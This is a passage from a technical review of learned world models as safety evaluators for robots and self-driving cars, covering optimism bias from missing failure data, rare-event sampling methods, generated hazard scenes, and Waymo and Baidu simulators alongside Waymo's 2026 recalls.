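The training data for this model included 300 failures among 2,000 recorded attempts. The model still gave about 80% of failing actions a value above 0.5. Repeating the failures more often in training lowered this only to 78%. A complete absence of failures therefore cannot explain these high values, and a developer who only stopped deleting failures might see little improvement.

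Their method, CureWM, makes new failures from successful demonstrations. It leaves the first part of a demonstration unchanged, alters the action from a chosen moment at several levels of severity, and runs each version in the simulator. Many altered attempts still succeed, since a slightly tilted wrist often does no harm. CureWM keeps those too, so the model can learn how large an error has to be before the attempt fails. The team added 242 failures and 580 successes, all from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal.

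The tests used three measures. Optimism is the share of failing actions with a value above 0.5. False alarms are the successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful action gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table compares the repaired model with one that had the same amount of extra training on the original data.

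| Group of tasks | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 3% → 3% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99% → 99% |

On the Goal tasks, the model improved from chance level to distinguishing success from failure fairly well, but it also gave more false alarms. Some of this change carried over to the Spatial and Object tasks, although the model was not trained on altered attempts at those tasks. The table shows the best of four repaired models. Across all four, optimism on the Goal tasks ranged from 30% to 43%.

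The test was also fairly close to the training data. Only 53 of the 484 failing actions came from demonstrations absent from the original data. The repair still helped on those, reducing optimism from 28% to 11%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

The predicted video improved much less than the predicted value. In a first set of 231 failures, value optimism fell from 73% to 28%, while the share of predicted images that looked more like success than failure fell only from 56% to 45%. An engineer who judges a policy by watching rollouts would therefore see less benefit than the headline figure suggests.

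The team also tested a different model on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. After further training on successes only, the model's prediction was closer to the successful outcome for 27 of 30 failing actions. After training that included real failures, this fell to 10. The measure compares compressed images and seems to overcount successes. For the first 15 actions, it counted 13 successes for the model trained further on successes only and 6 for the model trained with failures. Human raters counted 8 for an earlier version with less training and 0 for the model trained with failures, which also supports the improvement.

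### When lower optimism is only pessimism

LIBERO-10 has by far the lowest optimism in the table, at 3%, but the model scores nearly every action as a failure, including 99% of successful ones, so it does not distinguish failures from successes. The likely reason is that LIBERO-10 consists of long tasks and the value shrinks by 1% for every step that remains before success. Even a certain success scores below 0.5 if it is more than about 69 steps away.

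Training data can cause the same problem. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures collected by letting the policy run until it failed with 140 made by altering copies of successful runs. They kept the number of failures in each task, the added successes and the length of training the same for both.

| Added failures | Optimism | Mean value of failing actions | Mean value of successful actions | Gap |
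|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| Freshly collected | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Altered copies | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures lowered optimism by 12 points, but most of this change was general pessimism, because they lowered the value of successful actions almost as much as that of failing ones. The altered copies lowered the value of failing actions by 0.131 and that of successful actions by only 0.010.

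Altered copies probably work better because each one matches a successful run until the mistake. When a policy fails on its own, its movements usually differ from a successful run's from the start, and the model has to learn which difference caused the failure. This fits the earlier theorem that a model can ignore the action if it was trained on only one action in each situation.

However, the test favoured the altered copies, because its failing actions came from the same six kinds of alteration. Fresh failures might have done better in a test on other fresh failures. Xu and colleagues accept that the result does not show that policy failures are ineffective in general.

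Another model was trained with every altered attempt labelled as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, its optimism was 10%, against 17% for the correctly labelled model. Its mean value for successful actions had dropped to 0.147. On new failures its optimism was 58%, almost twice that of the correctly labelled model, so a developer who watched only optimism during training would have chosen the worse model.

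Pessimism is a fault in a safety evaluator because if nearly every rollout fails, engineers cannot tell a careful policy from a reckless one. For data cleaning, the comparison suggests that failures are most worth keeping when the dataset also contains a success that began in the same way.

### Simulated failures and a judge of generated video

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, checked whether added failures make a policy's estimated success rate more accurate. They replayed successful grasps in a simulator with the arm slightly out of place and kept the attempts in which the object hardly rose. Failures from the simulator made up 10% of the data for the last stage of training. The team then ran three policies on four tasks, both inside the world model and on a real robot. Let x be the real success rate and y the rate inside the model, both in per cent. The best-fitting lines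 were

without added failures: y = 0.76x + 18.4

with added failures: y = 0.82x + 10.5

By these lines, a policy that always fails on the real robot would appear to succeed 18% of the time in the first model and 11% in the second. For a policy that really succeeds 90% of the time, the estimates are 87% and 84%, so the models mainly overestimate bad policies. The correlation between real and predicted success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. The added failures would therefore have helped a developer little in ranking policies, but more in estimating how often a policy fails. The lines are approximate because they are based on only 12 combinations of policy and task.

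In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced false successes without recording any new failures. They altered recorded actions, used their world model to generate videos of the results, and had a second model score each video for visible defects, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. The second model had been trained on human judgements of tens of thousands of generated videos. Training the world model further on these scores cut the share of videos with a faulty interaction from 48% to 6% in 160 tests with altered actions.

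The scoring model also scores plausibility, but it does so by whether a video violates physics, not by how rare the event is. After a missed grasp, a successful outcome looks physically impossible, so penalising implausible video makes the failure more likely to appear. This differs from a traffic simulator whose rules label every collision as abnormal. The method can still miss false successes that look natural. For example, if a weak grip should let a cup slip, a video in which the grip holds may contain no visible defect.

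### Prophet, fine-tuned on successes

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result. Its world model, Prophet, was fine-tuned on BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings, using only successful demonstrations. Given poor actions, Prophet still generated realistic failures, in which the gripper stopped short of its target or touched the object and drifted away.

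The paper shows selected examples and does not report how often Prophet wrongly predicted success, so the degree of its optimism is unknown. Indirect evidence is more favourable. The team trained policies inside Prophet with a method that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. If Prophet had shown every attempt succeeding, the policies would have had nothing to learn from. After this training, three policies completed 6 to 18 percentage points more tasks in a separate simulator. Prophet must therefore have shown failures at least some of the time, and for the right attempts often enough for the training to help.

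Broad pretraining may explain this. Before the fine-tuning, Prophet trained on more than 31 million samples from several robot datasets. Zhang and colleagues selected part of this data for picture quality and reliable records of the arm's position, but they do not describe removing failed attempts. Two of the collections, USC Jaco Play and NYU Franka Play, contain play data, in which an operator moves objects more freely than in a demonstration. Such recordings could easily include missed grasps and dropped objects. If they do, Prophet learned from failures in datasets other than BRIDGE.

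Other models suggest that broad pretraining is not enough. DreamDojo was trained on a very large collection of videos of people, and MiraBench still found it optimistic. Prophet started from Cosmos-Predict 2, which Liu and colleagues found showed success too readily. Their own model had presumably trained on thousands of simulated failures, yet it did badly after it was adapted to successes alone. However, Prophet's pretraining included far more real robot data than that model's.

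The failures Prophet was tested on may also have been easy to predict. Every successful demonstration begins with a gripper moving towards a still object. A model can combine such moments to predict that the object will stay still if the gripper stops too soon, much as a driving model might build a rare event from ordinary parts. Successful demonstrations show much less about how a cup slips out of a weak grip. The near-successes that Liu and colleagues collected are even harder to predict, because the gripper ends up almost where it should be.

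A fairly simple experiment could distinguish between these explanations. The team could fine-tune two copies of the model on BRIDGE successes, one with the robot pretraining and one without. They could then run altered actions on a real arm to check the outcomes, and give both copies those same actions. Zhang and colleagues compared versions with and without pretraining on their own robot data and found that pretraining made the predicted motion more accurate, but they did not compare how well the versions predicted failure.

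### Failed tasks and dangerous failures

Most of the failures in these tests are not hazards. If a gripper misses a banana, the banana stays where it was. The same mistake can be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a kitchen knife, and none of the tests measures harm. For each of the six alterations, the table gives a rough judgement of when it would be dangerous and the AUROC that Xu and colleagues measured on the Goal tasks before and after the repair.

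| Mistake | Usual result | Dangerous if | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip too weak | Object stays put or falls | It is heavy, sharp or hot | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| Release too early | Object falls | It is heavy, sharp or hot | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Slip while carrying | Object falls | It is heavy, sharp or hot | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Tilted wrist | Object lands badly or spills | It holds hot or corrosive liquid | 0.41 | 0.72 |
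| Shaking on contact | Object gets knocked about | It is fragile or close to an edge | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Reaching too far | Arm hits something | A person is in the way | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The repair helped most with weak grips, early releases and tilted wrists, which can make the robot drop or spill something. It did not help with shaking. The model was already good at recognising when the arm reached too far, the mistake most likely to injure someone directly, but the test included only 33 such failures and no people.

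Planning failures, such as picking up the wrong object, are also mostly harmless in these tasks. The humanoid robot in WorldFailBench has to sweep up rubbish and collect clothes, where a mistake wastes time. Picking up the wrong medicine or chemical could hurt someone, even if every movement was smooth.

The type of failure also matters when developers add failures back into a dataset. The failures Wang and colleagues describe generating for ProWorld are missed grasps, which are easy to produce in a simulator and recognise automatically. Including them makes estimates of a policy's success rate more accurate. But a missed grasp leaves the object where it was, so a model can learn to predict it without learning how a full pan tips over or what happens when the arm hits a person's hand.

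## Whether rare-event sampling can recover missing hazards

Robots miss a grasp often enough for researchers to collect the failures, but a competent self-driving car rarely crashes, even in simulation. The plain way to estimate its failure rate is to run n random rollouts and count the failures. If the failure probability in the model is p, the relative error of that estimate is about

1 / √(n · p)

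Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p rollouts, or ten million for a failure that happens once in 100,000 rollouts. At 23 seconds per rollout, the speed of the neutral model in the dashcam study, ten million rollouts would take more than seven years.

In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) counted collisions in a much simpler simulator, in which two cars meet at a crossroads. About 800 million simulations over three weeks produced 5,020 collisions, or roughly one in 160,000.

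Rare-event sampling avoids most of this work by steering simulation towards unlikely events and then correcting the estimated probability for the steering. If data cleaning has made a hazard rare in a world model, steering may bring it back, depending on how engineers use the model. They may sample inside it, use it to guide a separate physics-based simulator, or build hazards directly without estimating how often they occur.

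### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers draw situations from a distribution Q that makes danger more common, and give each result a weight that undoes the change. As before, P₀ is the distribution of traffic situations, f(X) is the safety score and γ is the score below which a run counts as a failure. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(Xᵢ) ≤ γ] · P₀(Xᵢ) / Q(Xᵢ)

where 1[…] equals 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise.

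Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road in one scene in 10,000, the car hits 10% of these runners, and it never crashes otherwise. The true collision rate is then one in 100,000. An engineer changes the simulator so that half of all scenes contain a runner. In 2,000 runs, about 1,000 have a runner and about 100 end in a collision. To correct for the extra runners, the engineer weights each collision by (1/10,000) / (1/2), or 1/5,000. The estimated collision rate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 2,000, or one in 100,000, with an error of about 10%. Without the change to the simulator, it would take about ten million runs to get an error that small.

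Rare-event sampling usually speeds up testing much less when the danger depends on many variables at once than when an engineer knows exactly where it lies. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* reported speed-ups of 2 to 20 times over plain simulation for motorway traffic.

The method also requires Q to be able to produce every failure that P₀ can, which is called the support condition. If the engineer steers Q towards runners and leaves out lorries that shed their loads, crashes caused by falling loads never appear, and the omission can't be detected from the result. Drawing some runs from P₀ itself guards against this, but it doesn't help if P₀ is missing the hazard too.

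### Splitting

In splitting, engineers start with ordinary rollouts, pause them, copy those that have moved closer to danger and drop others. They don't need to know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) covers a well-known version called subset simulation.

Suppose the engineer defines five stages by progressively smaller gaps between two cars, ending in contact. If 10% of rollouts reach the first stage, and 10% of those at each stage reach the next, the collision probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With independent copies, 4,500 rollouts per stage would give an error of 10%, so 22,500 rollouts would replace the ten million that direct sampling needs for the same error. Real copies are not independent because they share a past, which reduces the gain.

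Splitting suits world models that draw each move at random, because two copies of the same moment soon diverge. Its weak point is the score used to choose which rollouts to copy. If the score measures only the current gap, splitting will drop a rollout in which a cyclist is still far away but about to swerve.

### Adaptive stress testing and learned failure samplers

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. At each step of the simulation, an adversary program chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed. It earns points for a crash and loses points for each improbable choice, usually in proportion to the logarithm of that choice's probability. Over many attempts, it learns to cause a crash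 with as little improbable behaviour as possible.

The result is a set of examples rather than a failure rate. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) note that an early version handled only one automated car and one or two pedestrians. They trained the surrounding vehicles with a reward only for crashes. This finds many failures but makes the traffic more aggressive than real traffic.

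Other methods use the search to estimate the probability with less computation. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) combines a trained adversary with importance sampling. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a fast statistical model that predicts where a slow simulator will fail, use it to choose the next runs, and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

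A learned failure sampler generates disturbances that are likely to cause a crash. In the crossroads study, the disturbances are errors in the car's measurements of the other vehicle's position and speed. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion model that turns random noise into a sequence of 23 measurement errors in 1,000 small steps. The model's inputs are the starting positions and speeds and a target for the smallest gap between the cars. The team set the target to zero to get collisions, then ran the simulator with the generated errors. Between 0.5% and 21% of the sequences caused a collision, depending on the other car's direction.

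The team also trained a version that needs only one step. It generated 1,000 sequences in 0.28 seconds instead of 25, but the collisions were less varied. Measuring this loss required comparing them with the collisions found in the 800 million plain simulation runs. On a scale where 1 means that the samples capture the full variety of those collisions, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20 for cars coming from the north.

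The paper leaves unclear how much more efficient the sampler is than plain simulation, because it reports two very different collision rates for the same standard controller. In the large count, the controller crashed about once per 160,000 runs, but in a later test it crashed 29 times in 130,000 runs.

### Bias that sampling leaves untouched

All these methods reduce the error from having too few runs, but none corrects the world model. Suppose the model in the pedestrian example learned from cleaned data. The engineer again puts a runner in half of the 2,000 scenes, but now the weights use the model's own frequency of runners.

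| What cleaning removed | Runners in the model | Collisions in 2,000 steered runs | Weight of each | Estimated collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1/5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90% of runners | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1/50,000 | 1 in a million |
| 90% of collisions | 1 in 11,000 | 11 | 1/5,500 | 1 in a million |
| All runners | None | 100, if the model can still simulate a runner on request | 0 | 0 |

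In the last row, the simulated car hits 100 people, but the correctly weighted estimate of the collision rate is still zero. A model may be able to render a runner on a prescribed path, but if it assigns that path zero probability, collisions on that path add nothing to the estimate.

Lecture slides from CUSO, a network of universities in western Switzerland, give the general rule:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

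More runs or better steering reduce the variance but not the bias. If cleaning removed 90% of the runners, the bias is 90% of the true rate. With a sampling error of 10% of the estimate, the total error is 90.01% of the true rate. Perfect sampling would reduce that only to 90%, and the narrower error bars would make the wrong estimate look more reliable.

Splitting fails in the same way. If the model never lets a driver react too late, every copy ends with the car stopping in time. Adaptive stress testing works better when the model has only made a hazard rarer. Understating the hazard's probability tenfold lowers the adversary's score by only the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3 points, so the search may still find it. But the search will never choose a move that has zero probability under the model, because the penalty would be infinite.

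None of these studies trained a model both with and without a plausibility filter, but the arithmetic is the same whether a filter deleted the runners or nobody recorded them.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem because P₀ does not have to come from the world model. Stanford AI Lab explains that engineers may base the distribution of disturbances on expert knowledge or learn it from real data. If roadside counts show that a pedestrian runs out in one scene in 10,000, the engineer can use that figure in the weights. This corrects the estimate where cleaning removed runners, provided the model handles the rest of the scene properly. It can't correct the estimate where cleaning removed collisions, because that model has the wrong probability of a crash once somebody runs out. The engineer also has to know which hazard is missing.

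Many traffic studies do learn P₀ from recordings. According to Sun and colleagues' review of earlier test methods, the motorway study with the 2-to-20-fold speed-up took its driver model from the NGSIM recordings. Any shortage of emergencies in those recordings, or any excess created by tracking errors, would carry over into the study's estimate of crash probability.

### A learned model as a guide

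Engineers can avoid some of this bias by using the learned model to select which simulations to continue and a physics-based simulator to compute the outcomes. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* tests this approach on heatwaves in France and the US Midwest.

The physics-based simulator is PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model. The learned model is an emulator, a neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim output to imitate it. The team started 400 PlaSim simulations from almost identical weather on 2 July. On days 20, 25 and 30, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each simulation's current state, and their average temperature for the first week of August became the simulation's score. The team copied the simulations with higher scores, dropped those with lower scores, and made tiny changes in air pressure so that the copies would diverge. At the first selection,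 a simulation one standard deviation above average got about five times as many copies as an average one, and the team reduced each copy's weight in the final estimate by the same factor.

With 400 simulations, this method accurately estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the reference data. With 400 plain simulations, the estimates were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. The method also produced examples of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves with less than a hundredth of the simulations usually needed. The improvement in the probability estimates was also more than 100-fold for the Midwest, but for France it peaked at 25-fold and fell to about 10-fold for the rarest events.

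These figures exclude the emulator's computing time. PlaSim is so fast that the emulator ran only about ten times faster, and each simulation needed 100 forecasts at every selection, so the actual reduction in computing time in this experiment was probably much smaller. With a detailed climate model, which can be thousands of times slower than an emulator, the forecasts would add little to the total computing time.

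When the team ran the emulator alone 50,000 times, it gave the wrong frequency even for events expected about once a decade. It still guided the sampling well, because that only requires ranking the simulations roughly in the right order. PlaSim then determines what happens, and the weights correct for the selection.

In the long run, a blind spot in the guide therefore only makes the search less efficient. With a limited number of simulations, though, an inefficient search can be hard to distinguish from one that can't find the event. The team also tried a common scoring rule that ranks simulations by their current temperature, which is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks ahead. With this rule, they found nothing more extreme than a heatwave expected about once in 100 years, which falsely suggested an upper limit. An engineer looking at the curve would not know that enough simulations would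 have produced hotter ones.

In driving, developers could similarly use a world model to choose which runs of a physics-based simulator to continue. If the world model wrongly predicted that a runner would stop at the kerb, the simulator could still show a collision, provided the selection kept some of the runs that lead to one. But equations of motion describe tyres and brakes, not whether a driver is looking at the road, so simulators usually need a separate model of human behaviour. If developers fit that model to the same cleaned recordings, it will have the same bias. The weather study has a similar limit, since it compares its results with PlaSim and does not test how well PlaSim represents real heatwaves.

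### Building storms to order

Some researchers construct the hazard they want directly, without using probabilities. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) looked for a small change in the starting weather that would have made Fiona turn west and strike the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines equations of motion with learned corrections. Because the model is differentiable, a computer can work out how each change in the starting weather affects the forecast two days later. The method adjusts the starting weather 1,000 times to reduce

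J = (z − g)² + a · D + b · S

z is the air pressure where Sandy came ashore, and g is a very low target for that pressure. D is the average squared change to the starting weather, and S penalises sudden jumps in the first hour of the forecast. The constants a and b weight these two penalties.

The altered Fiona turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy and 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast. Four other hurricanes also became stronger than Sandy. When Hakim and Agrawal instead made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting weather, none produced a comparable storm. The search is therefore very efficient at finding an extreme outcome, but it doesn't estimate how likely that outcome is.

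A search that uses a learned model will miss hazards the model can't represent. The grid Hakim and Agrawal used is too coarse to show a hurricane's core, so their search can't find a disaster that depends on what happens there. Finer versions of the model, started from the same altered weather, still produced storms of 927 and 929 hPa, which makes the result more credible. But a model's errors can also produce storms that the real atmosphere could not, and Hakim and Agrawal recommend checking the storms the search finds in a detailed conventional model.

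### World Engine and its recorded starting points

*World Engine* (2026) describes a system that builds dangerous traffic scenes and uses them to improve a driving policy. The team first trained a policy on recorded driving. They then had it plan a path through each of roughly 50,000 recorded scenes and flagged the 5,340 where the path hit something or left the road. They rebuilt the flagged scenes as three-dimensional models that software can render from new camera positions. A learned traffic model generated new behaviour for the other road users, for example by sending a nearby car towards where the policy's car was heading. Finally, the team trained the policy on the simulated drives, with a reward for safety, progress and comfort.

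The main test used 288 difficult four-second scenes. Success means the car neither crashed nor left the road. The overall score also counts progress, comfort and safe distances.

| Further training | Success rate | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary recorded scenes | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Difficult recorded scenes | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Simulated drives without the traffic model | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
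| Full system | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The recorded scenes alone did not raise the success rate, so the simulated drives were important. The traffic model added another 11 percentage points, but progress fell, which suggests that the policy also became more cautious. The team selected scenes in which baseline models tended to fail, which favours any policy that differs from them. This selection can't explain the whole gain, because further training on ordinary scenes lowered the success rate. The team extrapolates that matching the gain with recorded driving alone would take 10 to 14 times as much data.

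The team then applied the method to Huawei's driving system, which had already trained on more than 80,000 hours of recordings. In simulation, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5%, collisions at junctions by 24.1%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 15.8%. On about 200 km of roads in Shanghai, the improved policy needed no safety intervention and the original needed one. The road test is too short to add much evidence, because a car that needs one intervention every 200 km on average still has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without any.

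The system can only start from recorded situations, as the team acknowledges. The public version trains on NAVSIM's training scenes, which exclude those that the human driver handled badly, so filtering removed some dangerous starting points before the search began. The system can recover part of this loss, since it may turn a scene that ended safely into a crash, but it can't rebuild a junction or a kind of encounter that appears only in the excluded scenes.

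### Attacks on a particular planner

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) design each dangerous scene for the policy they want to improve. They worked with SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which plan from camera images. In about 96% of both policies' simulated collisions, the policy had detected the other car, so the fault lay mainly in planning.

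Searching for attacks with the complete policy would require new video for every attempt. The researchers therefore copied only its planning part and trained a small adapter to feed it the positions of road users instead of images. They then adjusted another car's steering and acceleration step by step until it was likely to hit the car driven by the copy. The search kept attacks that differed in angle and timing to avoid finding the same crash repeatedly. For each attack, a separate program worked out an escape path for the policy to learn. The researchers turned only the best 50 scenes per policy into video.

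The table gives collision rates in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that tests policies against stationary cars, oncoming cars and cars approaching from the side. Each kind of further training used 50 scenes.

| Scenes used for further training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from a slightly wrong path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
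| Close passes not aimed at either policy | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks designed for the other policy | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Attacks designed for the same policy | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Both policies improved most on attacks designed for them, by a large margin for DiffusionDrive, and ordinary driving hardly changed. In recorded scenes, however, the copies predicted only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's. Seyam and colleagues accept this because a missed weakness only reduces coverage. That is fair for training, where 50 useful scenes are better than none, but a safety evaluator that missed half of the collisions would give a badly wrong failure rate.

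A policy that improves on generated hazards may also be no safer against real ones. In the same study, an improvement didn't carry over even between two artificial tests. Training DiffusionDrive on the close passes cut its collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63% on Challenger, a test made of similar close passes, but the policy did no better than before in NeuroNCAP. The other cars and the scene in Challenger don't respond to the policy, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an engineer who had used only Challenger would have believed that the policy had become much safer.

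Each attack scene contains one hostile car and no hostile pedestrians or cyclists. The halved collision rate in NeuroNCAP is therefore good evidence about conflicts with a single car, but tells us very little about a child running into the road. To test whether generated hazards cover real ones, researchers would need crashes and near-crashes that were not used to build the generator.

### Plausibility rules inside the generators

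Generators also apply plausibility rules, which can exclude a real hazard that survived data cleaning. In World Engine, the traffic model pushes vehicles apart if their outlines overlap, smooths sharp accelerations and pulls vehicles back towards the nearest lane if they stray too far. A final check rejects scenes in which any vehicle leaves the legal road area. If 30 attempts in a row fail the checks, the system stops generating from that starting scene.

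These rules closely resemble the overlap checks, acceleration limits and map checks that developers use to clean recordings. The rules remove motion that no car could follow, but they also make it hard to generate a collision between two other cars just ahead, a violent swerve or a car that mounts the pavement.

Kim and Choi build crashes backwards, by placing a new vehicle in contact with the test vehicle and then generating the path that led there. They use a model of ordinary Waymo traffic to choose a likely position, speed and direction for the new vehicle, whereas earlier methods placed it at random and often produced crashes that made no sense on the map. They then replace each movement with the nearest one from a fixed list of recorded motions. Policies trained on the resulting scenes had 31% fewer collisions in a set of dangerous Waymo scenarios. However, the method is unlikely to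 produce a driver coming the wrong way down a road, because ordinary traffic contains almost no wrong-way driving. If the list has no very hard braking, perhaps because smoothing has softened it, the method will replace such braking with something milder.

Seyam and colleagues limit the attacking car to realistic steering and acceleration and require it to stay on the road and clear of other vehicles. They also reject an attack if the target car, reacting after one second, has no escape path that stays at least 4 metres from the attacker. This rule removes 15% of attacks. Some of these crashes may be avoidable if the target reacts faster or passes closer to the attacker. The rest are unavoidable, but a safety evaluator still has to count them.

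Hakim and Agrawal measured how much one plausibility rule matters by changing the penalty on alterations to the starting weather.

| Penalty, relative to the main experiment | Lowest pressure of the altered Fiona |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| Standard | 919 hPa |
| 5 times as strong | 940 hPa |
| 10 times as strong | 950 hPa |

The strength of the worst storm therefore depends heavily on a setting they describe as arbitrary. Developers of traffic generators could run the same kind of test by relaxing one rule at a time and saving the scenes it would have rejected. People could then sort those scenes into glitches and believable hazards, with help from records of real crashes like those used in RCG.

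## Learned simulators as safety evaluators on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, both test their driving software in world models. Their announcements describe rare events the models can produce but give no measure of accuracy, such as collision recall on known crashes.

### The Waymo World Model and Apollo World

Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model in February. The company adapted it from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose world model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. After further training, the Waymo model can generate lidar readings along with camera images. Engineers can choose the car's route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a change, such as snow or nightfall, in words. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

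Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded residential street with floating furniture, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and an elephant. In another example, the car evades a wrong-way driver. That simulation begins with a real event and then switches to generated images.

Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own recordings learns from limited experience, whereas Genie 3's training lets engineers explore situations the fleet has never encountered. This argument is reasonable, and it applies to filtering too, because the broader video collection might still contain a hazard that cleaning removed from the driving logs. But Waymo does not describe how either collection was cleaned, and a model that can generate a flood on request may still be wrong about how other drivers behave in one.

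Waymo mentions that engineers can replay a drive in which the car yielded to check whether it could safely have driven more confidently. This use is especially sensitive to optimism bias. A world model with survivorship bias would show the more confident drive ending safely too often, and the engineers might then make the car more assertive.

Baidu presented Apollo World on 3 November 2026. *Baidu Unveils Apollo World* (Sia, 2026) reports that the company already uses it to test and validate its robotaxi. Apollo World turns high-risk events from real trips into repeatable tests and can generate situations that no car has met. *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (DoNews, 2026), a Chinese column with a promotional tone, adds that each simulated driver, cyclist and pedestrian makes its own decisions. The simulated robotaxi completes whole trips, from accepting an order to dropping off the passenger.

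Baidu says Apollo World can simulate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, and that its real fleet has driven more than 350 million kilometres. At that rate, Apollo World would need almost ten years to simulate that much driving. Suppose a robotaxi has one serious crash per million kilometres. Estimating that rate to within 10% by plain simulation would require about 100 crashes, which would take 1,000 days.

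Apollo World's value therefore depends on which situations engineers run in it. Baidu selects "high-value" situations from its driving data but does not explain how. If an automatic check dismissed a real near-crash as a tracking error before that selection, nobody would turn it into a test.

Baidu also proposed five criteria for judging world models. Events must follow from earlier ones, the world must respond to the car's actions, and the model should be physically accurate, remain stable over long simulations and run in real time. None of the criteria requires hazards to occur at the right frequency, so a model in which every other driver always brakes in time could do well on all five. Zeng and Dong likewise warn that better-looking video or more accurate prediction of recorded drives does not necessarily lead to safer behaviour once a policy is making the decisions.

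### Recalls over flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo's cars had trouble with two familiar hazards in 2026. According to Waymo's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

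The other hazard was closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo finished updating its software on 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

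*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, and filed two more recalls on 19 November.

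| Filed in 2026 | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,791 | Slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Avoid places and times with a high flood risk; a final remedy was still to come |
| 2 July | 3,871 | May enter freeway construction zones at speed | Software update |
| 19 November | 4,488 | May enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November |
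| 19 November | 4,488 | May not respond properly to hand signals at junctions | Software update, completed on 6 November |

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, but the recall over hand signals followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer.

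The public evidence does not support blaming these failures on a gap in Waymo's world model. In the flood, the car detected the water, so the fault was more likely in how it responded. Waymo had also shown the Waymo World Model generating a flooded street two months earlier, but that street was a quiet cul-de-sac, and the recall concerns faster roads. Engineers may never have tested flood water at higher speeds, or they may have tested it with water that was easier to cross.

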